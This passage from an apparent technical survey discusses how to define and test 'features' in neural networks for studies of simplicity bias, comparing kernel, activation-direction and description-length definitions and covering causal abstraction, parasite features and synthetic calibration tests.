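With 100 examples, the distributions of dimensionalities looked alike for true and shuffled labels. With 20,000 they differed, but the study is inconsistent about how. The main text attributes a sparse pattern, in which a few features are well above zero and the rest are near it, to the first layer of the network trained on true labels, while the histogram caption attributes such a pattern to shuffled labels. Rescaling the output could also change the distribution considerably. Nobody could judge the quality of a network's features from such a histogram without already knowing which inputs matter.

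Göring and colleagues conclude that these measures capture the *strength* of feature learning, meaning how much a representation changes, but not its *quality*, meaning how much the change helps. They measure quality by the feature learning gap:

gap = test error of the fixed-kernel predictor − test error of the trained network

On the staircase function, the gap became large after about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, the two predictors performed similarly up to about 10,000.

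The distinction is useful, but quality in this sense does not help detect shortcuts, because a shortcut that still works on the test data also widens the gap.

### A condition on finished networks

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a condition on the weights at the end of training. It applies to any layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. The matrix WᵀW describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction of its input, because hᵀWᵀWh is the squared length of Wh. With n training examples and a weight penalty of strength λ, the theorem states that

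WᵀW = −(g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + … + gₙhₙᵀ)/(nλ)

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. (Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not an eigenvalue.)

The proof starts from convergence, where the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero, so the gradients of the data loss and the penalty cancel. Multiplying that equation by Wᵀ gives the theorem. For example, suppose a single weight w must map an input of 1 to an output of 1 under the loss (w − 1)²/2, with a penalty of strength 0.25. The best weight is 0.8. The gradient with respect to the input is (0.8 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.16, and dividing 0.16 by 0.25 gives 0.64, which is 0.8².

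In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two sides of the formula matched closely at convergence. The researchers also built the formula into a kernel method that repeatedly re-estimates which input directions matter. This method averaged 85.2 per cent accuracy on 120 tabular datasets, compared with 83.7 per cent for the same kind of kernel without feature learning. It found the relevant bits when the target was the parity of two to four bits out of 50. It also learned modular addition, with the same delay between fitting the training data and generalising as in neural networks.

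An earlier proposal, the Neural Feature Ansatz, predicts WᵀW from how sensitive the output is to each direction, and it often works about as well as the theorem. Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed data on which the Ansatz fails. The label was 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but almost every input was (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point, the output responds only to the first two coordinates, but fitting the second product requires much larger weights. The theorem's prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the actual WᵀW, compared with less than 0.068 for the Ansatz's prediction.

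The theorem requires a penalty on the weights, and the two sides of its equation match poorly during most of training, so it does not give the order in which a network learns features. It also holds for any labels, so a network trained to convergence on shuffled labels satisfies it, as does one that relies only on colour. Both sides of the equation depend on the trained network, so the theorem can be used to check a solution, but not to predict which of several solutions training will reach.

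### Finding colour among the eigenfunctions

With the kernel definitions, researchers can calculate the order of learning before training, which they cannot do in many studies of simplicity bias. For a very wide network, the kernel's eigenvalues before training show which components the network will fit first, so the claim that it learns those components early is not true by definition.

Those components are difficult to connect with colour and shape. In the example with four images, colour and shape were separate eigenvectors because they varied independently. Suppose the training set contains only the white swan and the brown bear, so that either property predicts the label, as in most studies of simplicity bias. The same linear model now has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, and its trained output is (4c + s)/5. It would give a brown swan a score of −0.6 and classify it as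 a bear. The kernel correctly predicts this mistake, but it gives us only one feature, a blend of colour and shape, and the model relies on that blend completely. We can say that the model relies mostly on colour only if we already know that c and s are the properties of interest.

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tested whether eigenvectors can match known properties. In a network that had learned addition modulo 29, the first 56 eigenvectors covered almost exactly the same space as the sine and cosine waves that its first layer was known to use. The next 56 matched the waves that the second layer used. The first match was present before training, because it follows from the symmetry of the data and the network's structure. The second grew during training, fastest around when the network began to generalise.

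Lin then examined Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 passages from simple stories and 14 grammatical properties of the next word. For 13 of them, the best eigenvector detected the property better than the best of an equal number of directions along which the activations varied most. For nouns, the eigenvector's AUC was 0.99 and the other direction's was 0.96. These are correlations, and Lin did not test whether altering the model along an eigenvector changes its behaviour. The comparison also needed a program that labels grammar, without which Lin would not have known which of the 450 eigenvectors best detected nouns.

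## What would a formal definition have to satisfy?

Kunin and colleagues contrast two ways of defining features. Interpretability researchers tie features to concepts that people recognise, but usually without precise mathematics. Learning theorists define them exactly, through the neural tangent kernel, but the resulting features are hard to interpret. To study simplicity bias in data that nobody constructed, researchers need a definition that is precise and also captures recognisable properties such as colour and shape.

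### Eight requirements

The following list is drawn from those failures and does not appear in any single source. As before, a feature is a property of the input that a classifier could use for prediction.

- Generality: the definition applies to any dataset and any model. Lists of built-in features exist only where someone wrote a recipe for the data.
- Exclusion: trivial features, such as the correct label or the network's own score, do not count. Otherwise every accurate classifier relies on exactly one feature.
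- Identity: the definition settles when two descriptions are of the same feature. Otherwise one researcher can count the days of the week as one feature and another can count seven.
- Ranking: it orders features by simplicity without using what the network under study has learned. Otherwise the claim that networks prefer simple features is true by definition.
- Intervention: an experimenter can change one feature, hold the others fixed and measure the effect. Accuracy on ordinary data cannot separate colour from shape when both predict the label.
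- Coverage: it includes nonlinear features, such as distance from a centre, and features that take several numbers, such as a position on a circle.
- Recovery: on constructed datasets, it finds the features that the makers put there.
- Estimation: researchers can apply it with a finite sample and a practical amount of computing.

The list does not require features to be intelligible, because networks can rely on patterns that people have no word for. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) defines features so that the network must use them, but the list does not, because under that definition a network could never ignore a feature.

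### How the proposals compare

| Requirement | Any function of the input | Built-in features | LD-SB subspace | Activation directions | Kernel eigenfunctions | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Yes | No | Yes | Networks only | Networks only | Partly |
| Exclusion | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Identity | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Ranking | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
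| Intervention | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Coverage | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Recovery | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Estimation | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

If any function of the input counts as a feature, the definition is fully general, but the label also counts as a feature. Two features are the same only if their functions are equal, so every blend of colour and shape is a new feature. The definition doesn't rank features, and nobody can change one function's value while holding all the others fixed. Each function returns a single number, so describing a position on a circle takes two features. The definition covers the features built into a dataset, along with every other function of the input. Researchers can use a sample to estimate how useful one function is, but they can't test every function.

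Built-in features meet almost every requirement because the dataset's makers chose them in advance. They meet the recovery requirement only by definition. Researchers can rank slab features rigorously by counting linear pieces, but rankings of image features often rest on intuition. Built-in features don't meet the generality requirement, which is the reason for seeking a formal definition.

LD-SB applies to any classifier whose inputs are lists of numbers, and its swap is an intervention that works on ordinary data. But for a nearly linear classifier, the subspace may contain little more than the direction of the classifier's own score, and the remainder condition rules out only some of these cases. LD-SB defines the subspace without defining or ranking the features inside it. The subspace can have several dimensions, but LD-SB misses features such as the length of the input. It recovers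 a linear coordinate among slabs, but in MNIST-CIFAR the digit was most likely still readable after the researchers removed one direction.

If a feature is defined as a direction in activation space, it can represent a nonlinear property of the input, and researchers can edit it. But a network's last layer computes each class score along a direction, so this definition also counts the network's own answer as a feature. The angles between directions depend on the coordinates, the directions in a dictionary change with its size, and the available measure of a direction's complexity comes from the trained network. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* adds that inputs can be separated along a direction in a middle layer but no longer be distinct at the output.

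Kernel eigenfunctions give the best ranking of features, since researchers can calculate the eigenvalues before training. The labels play no part in that calculation, although the kernel of a trained network may have adapted to them. Identity holds only when the eigenvalues differ. In the earlier example of four images, colour had twice the scale of shape. With equal scales, each would have an eigenvalue of 4, and so would every blend of the two. The kernel would then give no reason to prefer colour and shape to their sum and difference. The eigenvectors matched the known waves in modular addition, but Lin calls the general hypothesis an empirical conjecture. The definition also gives no way to change a photograph's value on one eigenfunction alone.

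Description length ranks features but does not find them, so someone must first supply candidates such as colour and shape. Two different features can have the same length, and the length does not show an experimenter what to change in the input. But the measure works for any property that a network can learn to report. Its ranking doesn't use the competition between features that it is meant to predict, but it does depend on the learning algorithm, which may contain prior knowledge that shortens the description of some models, as Marty and colleagues note. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2ᵏ functions can have a description of k bits or fewer, so a limit on length would exclude many trivial features.

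### Requirements that pull against each other

It seems reasonable that a definition should not depend on how the data are written down. If this applied to every one-to-one recoding, however, no ranking of simplicity would be possible. The earlier recoding of intervals swapped the distributions of coordinates u and v. Suppose a ranking puts u before v in the original data. If recoding makes no difference, u also comes before v in the recoded data. But the recoded data are the original data with the two names exchanged, so v must come before u. The ranking can avoid this contradiction only if u and v are tied.

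A definition can avoid this problem by permitting some recodings and forbidding others. Joshi and colleagues make a similar proposal for representations inside language models, where the permitted changes depend on the task. Classifying inputs into two groups still works after any invertible linear map and shift, because these preserve linear separability. Editing a single fact requires keeping the individual features separate. For counting thresholds, we could permit any continuous stretching of one coordinate at a time, since that never reorders intervals. But stretching also changes a feature's scale, and Hermann and colleagues found that networks are sensitive to scale. The choice of permitted recodings is therefore partly a claim about what networks are sensitive to, which experiments can test.

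Testing a feature by intervention conflicts with the aim of staying within the data. If every swan in the data is white and every bear is brown, separating colour from shape requires an image such as a brown swan, which never occurs in the data and may have no correct label. In MNIST-CIFAR, one class pairs zeros with automobiles and the other pairs ones with trucks, so a zero above a truck belongs to neither. Researchers label this image by its digit when they randomise the photographs, and by its photograph when they randomise the digits. Each test measures how much a network depends on one half of the image, but neither establishes what the network should output. Comparing the scores before and after a swap avoids this question because it requires no correct label.

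A formal definition has to cover every feature and exclude everything else, and these requirements conflict. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers transform the network's activations with a one-to-one map to find the relevant part of its internal state. They then copy that part from a run on one input to a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map may be any nonlinear function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm.

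The experiments agreed with the theorem. Language models with random weights had learned nothing, yet with flexible maps they passed every such test on a task that requires working out who received something in a sentence. Restricting the maps to linear ones prevents this but may miss features that the network stores nonlinearly. Simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so researchers could report a map's complexity along with its accuracy. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh one against the other.

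### Six levels of claim

Some disagreements about features arise because researchers are making claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels. For a feature such as whiteness and the activations of one layer, they are:

1. Representation: the layer encodes whiteness, in that some decoder predicts it better than a guess made without the activations.
2. Accessibility: a decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, recovers whiteness to within a stated error.
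3. Identification: a method recovers the direction of whiteness itself from samples of activations, apart from its sign, its scale and its place in the list.
4. Functional substitution: the network behaves the same when researchers replace the activations with a reconstruction.
5. Causal deployment: changing whiteness inside the network changes its behaviour through the pathway that the researchers propose.
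6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation predicts the results of interventions that played no part in building it.

A claim at one level does not always imply those before it. For example, researchers can show that an internal unit affects behaviour without identifying one of the network's own features. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a language model answered 129 two-choice questions perfectly. Adding harmful intent to the questions reduced its accuracy to 48.1 per cent, and suppressing a single dictionary entry related to refusal raised it to 93 per cent. The result is good evidence of causal deployment on those questions, but it doesn't show that the entry is a unique or indivisible feature.

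Functional substitution can also succeed without a full explanation. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement for parts of a language model. It reproduced the original exactly on a given prompt because error terms supplied whatever the recovered features missed. About 39 per cent of the weighted influence on the output passed through those terms.

Most claims about simplicity bias are about which features causally affect a network's output. If a network relies on colour, changing the colour changes its output. A network that ignores shape gives the same output when the shape changes. It may still represent shape, even in an accessible form, so a successful probe for shape is not evidence against simplicity bias.

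### Why claims about features need causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state claims about features in the language of causal inference. They use a hierarchy of three kinds of question, due to Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a language model that refuses some requests:

- Association: do the activations predict whether the model refuses?
- Intervention: does replacing the activations change how often it refuses?
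- Counterfactual: on a particular prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, would a given change have made it refuse?

Evidence that answers one question does not establish an answer to a later one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to be stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, researchers might write that a layer "encodes" a concept when they have shown only a correlation. The count depends on how one reads such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

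They also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. If altering one component changes a model's behaviour, that alteration is enough to produce the change, but altering other components might produce it too. The equivalent mistake in studies of simplicity bias would be to swap the colours, see the answers change, and conclude that shape plays no part. Shah and colleagues avoided this mistake by swapping each part of the input separately. Randomised accuracy is interventional evidence, so in this respect the experiments on constructed data are stronger than many studies of features inside networks.

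Interventions inside a network can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat a feature as a node in a causal graph, with an input side (what determines its value) and an output side (what its value affects). They show that a test can join the input side of one feature to the output side of another.

Suppose a layer of a language model stores two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman, and no later layer uses it. The model chooses a singular verb if n is negative and a plural verb if n is positive. Every test sentence has a singular subject, so n is always −1. We can rewrite (g, n) as (g, n − g), which is linear and one-to-one. A sentence about a man then changes from (−1, −1) to (−1, 0). If we replace its first number with the one from a sentence about a woman, we get (1, 0), which converts back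 to g = 1 and n = 1, so the model chooses a plural verb. This test would suggest that the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, although nothing in the model connects them.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They also found such maps in trained models. In Pythia-1B, one map made gender appear to control the verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found two dimensions that seemed to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition, a feature that other researchers had considered plausible. But removing both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model did not need the two dimensions, but it is not conclusive, because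 networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The angle between the direction that separates the inputs and the direction that steers the output can help identify a parasite. The two were at right angles in the parasitic cases, whereas a single direction could do both in genuine subject-verb agreement. Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient.

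Swapping parts of the *input* avoids this error. If we replace "man" with "woman" in the sentence itself, the model processes it normally and the verb stays singular. This is a good reason to define features as properties of the input and to test them by changing the input whenever possible.

### Constructed data as a calibration test

Researchers can test a definition of a feature on constructed datasets because they already know which features those datasets contain. *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) defends synthetic tests in causal machine learning on the same grounds. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a vaccine, so researchers need artificial data with known effects to test methods that estimate a vaccine's effect on an individual.

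Calibration can reveal failures that are not visible in other scores. In one test that Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary. Another type recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. With a real network, researchers would have had only the explained variance to judge by, because they would not have known the true directions.

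The scores also need calibration. Chanin built a dictionary from 4,096 true directions and gave it their exact values. It ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on one score from a standard benchmark, so the score must depend on something other than finding the right features.

A calibration test should include cases with nothing to find. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games, and used the dictionaries to reconstruct the board. The best dictionary scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a transformer with random weights. But at an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, one score was 0.52. It fell to 0.01 when they left out pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess.

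A definition of features as properties of the input must be able to recover the features built into a constructed dataset. If it can't find colour and digit in coloured digits, we have no reason to trust it on photographs of swans. A mismatch with the makers' list is harder to interpret when the definition concerns features inside a network. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may itself merge correlated features, in which case a dictionary that disagrees with the list could describe the network correctly. The fairest test uses networks already shown, by swapping features, to respond to each built-in feature separately.

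A definition may pass by exploiting how the data were made, so passing is not sufficient. For example, defining each input coordinate as a feature recovers every slab in Shah and colleagues' data before they apply the random rotation, but fails afterwards. A test should therefore vary the rotation, the scale of the features and the correlations between them, preferably in ways that whoever proposed the definition did not choose.

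Poinsot and colleagues show how much such choices can matter. Curth and colleagues had earlier found that a small change to the formula behind a benchmark substantially altered which methods did best. Poinsot and colleagues then examined a generator of realistic test data whose error was 0.17 in one published example but averaged 0.95 over 100 versions of the dataset, with a maximum of 9.45. They also observe that synthetic data contain only what researchers know how to model. A definition could therefore recover every feature that people have thought to build and still miss features in photographs that nobody has thought of.

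### One definition or several?

The main argument for a single general definition is that it would make studies comparable. Nobody can say how common simplicity bias is in ordinary data without a shared way of counting features. Separate definitions also make it easier for researchers to choose, after an experiment, the one that gives the result they want.

The main argument against a general definition is that some of its requirements conflict logically, so more ingenuity will not reconcile them. A definition that is unaffected by every recoding cannot also rank features by simplicity. Similar problems have led researchers to divide up related questions. Shi and colleagues replace "How many features does a model have?" with separate questions about how many a layer can represent, how many a decoder can read at once and how many a network can compute. Dictionary size is a separate number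 that the researcher chooses. Williams and colleagues see causal abstraction as support for such pluralism, because it allows descriptions at different levels to serve different explanatory goals.

Which of these requirements matter also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to explain why large networks do well on new data can measure the complexity of whole functions without using features. Someone worried about using a classifier at a different hospital needs to know which properties of a scan may change there and whether the classifier relies on them. A complete list of those properties matters less. Someone studying a network's internal calculations needs identity and causal tests, but may not need a ranking by simplicity.

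Several definitions, each written for a specific purpose, are therefore more promising than a single one, provided that researchers fix them before the experiment. The definitions could still share a form. In a study of simplicity bias, researchers would name the candidate features, the recodings they treat as harmless, the measure and learner they use to rank the features, and the swaps they count as changing only one feature. Readers could then compare studies that made the same choices.
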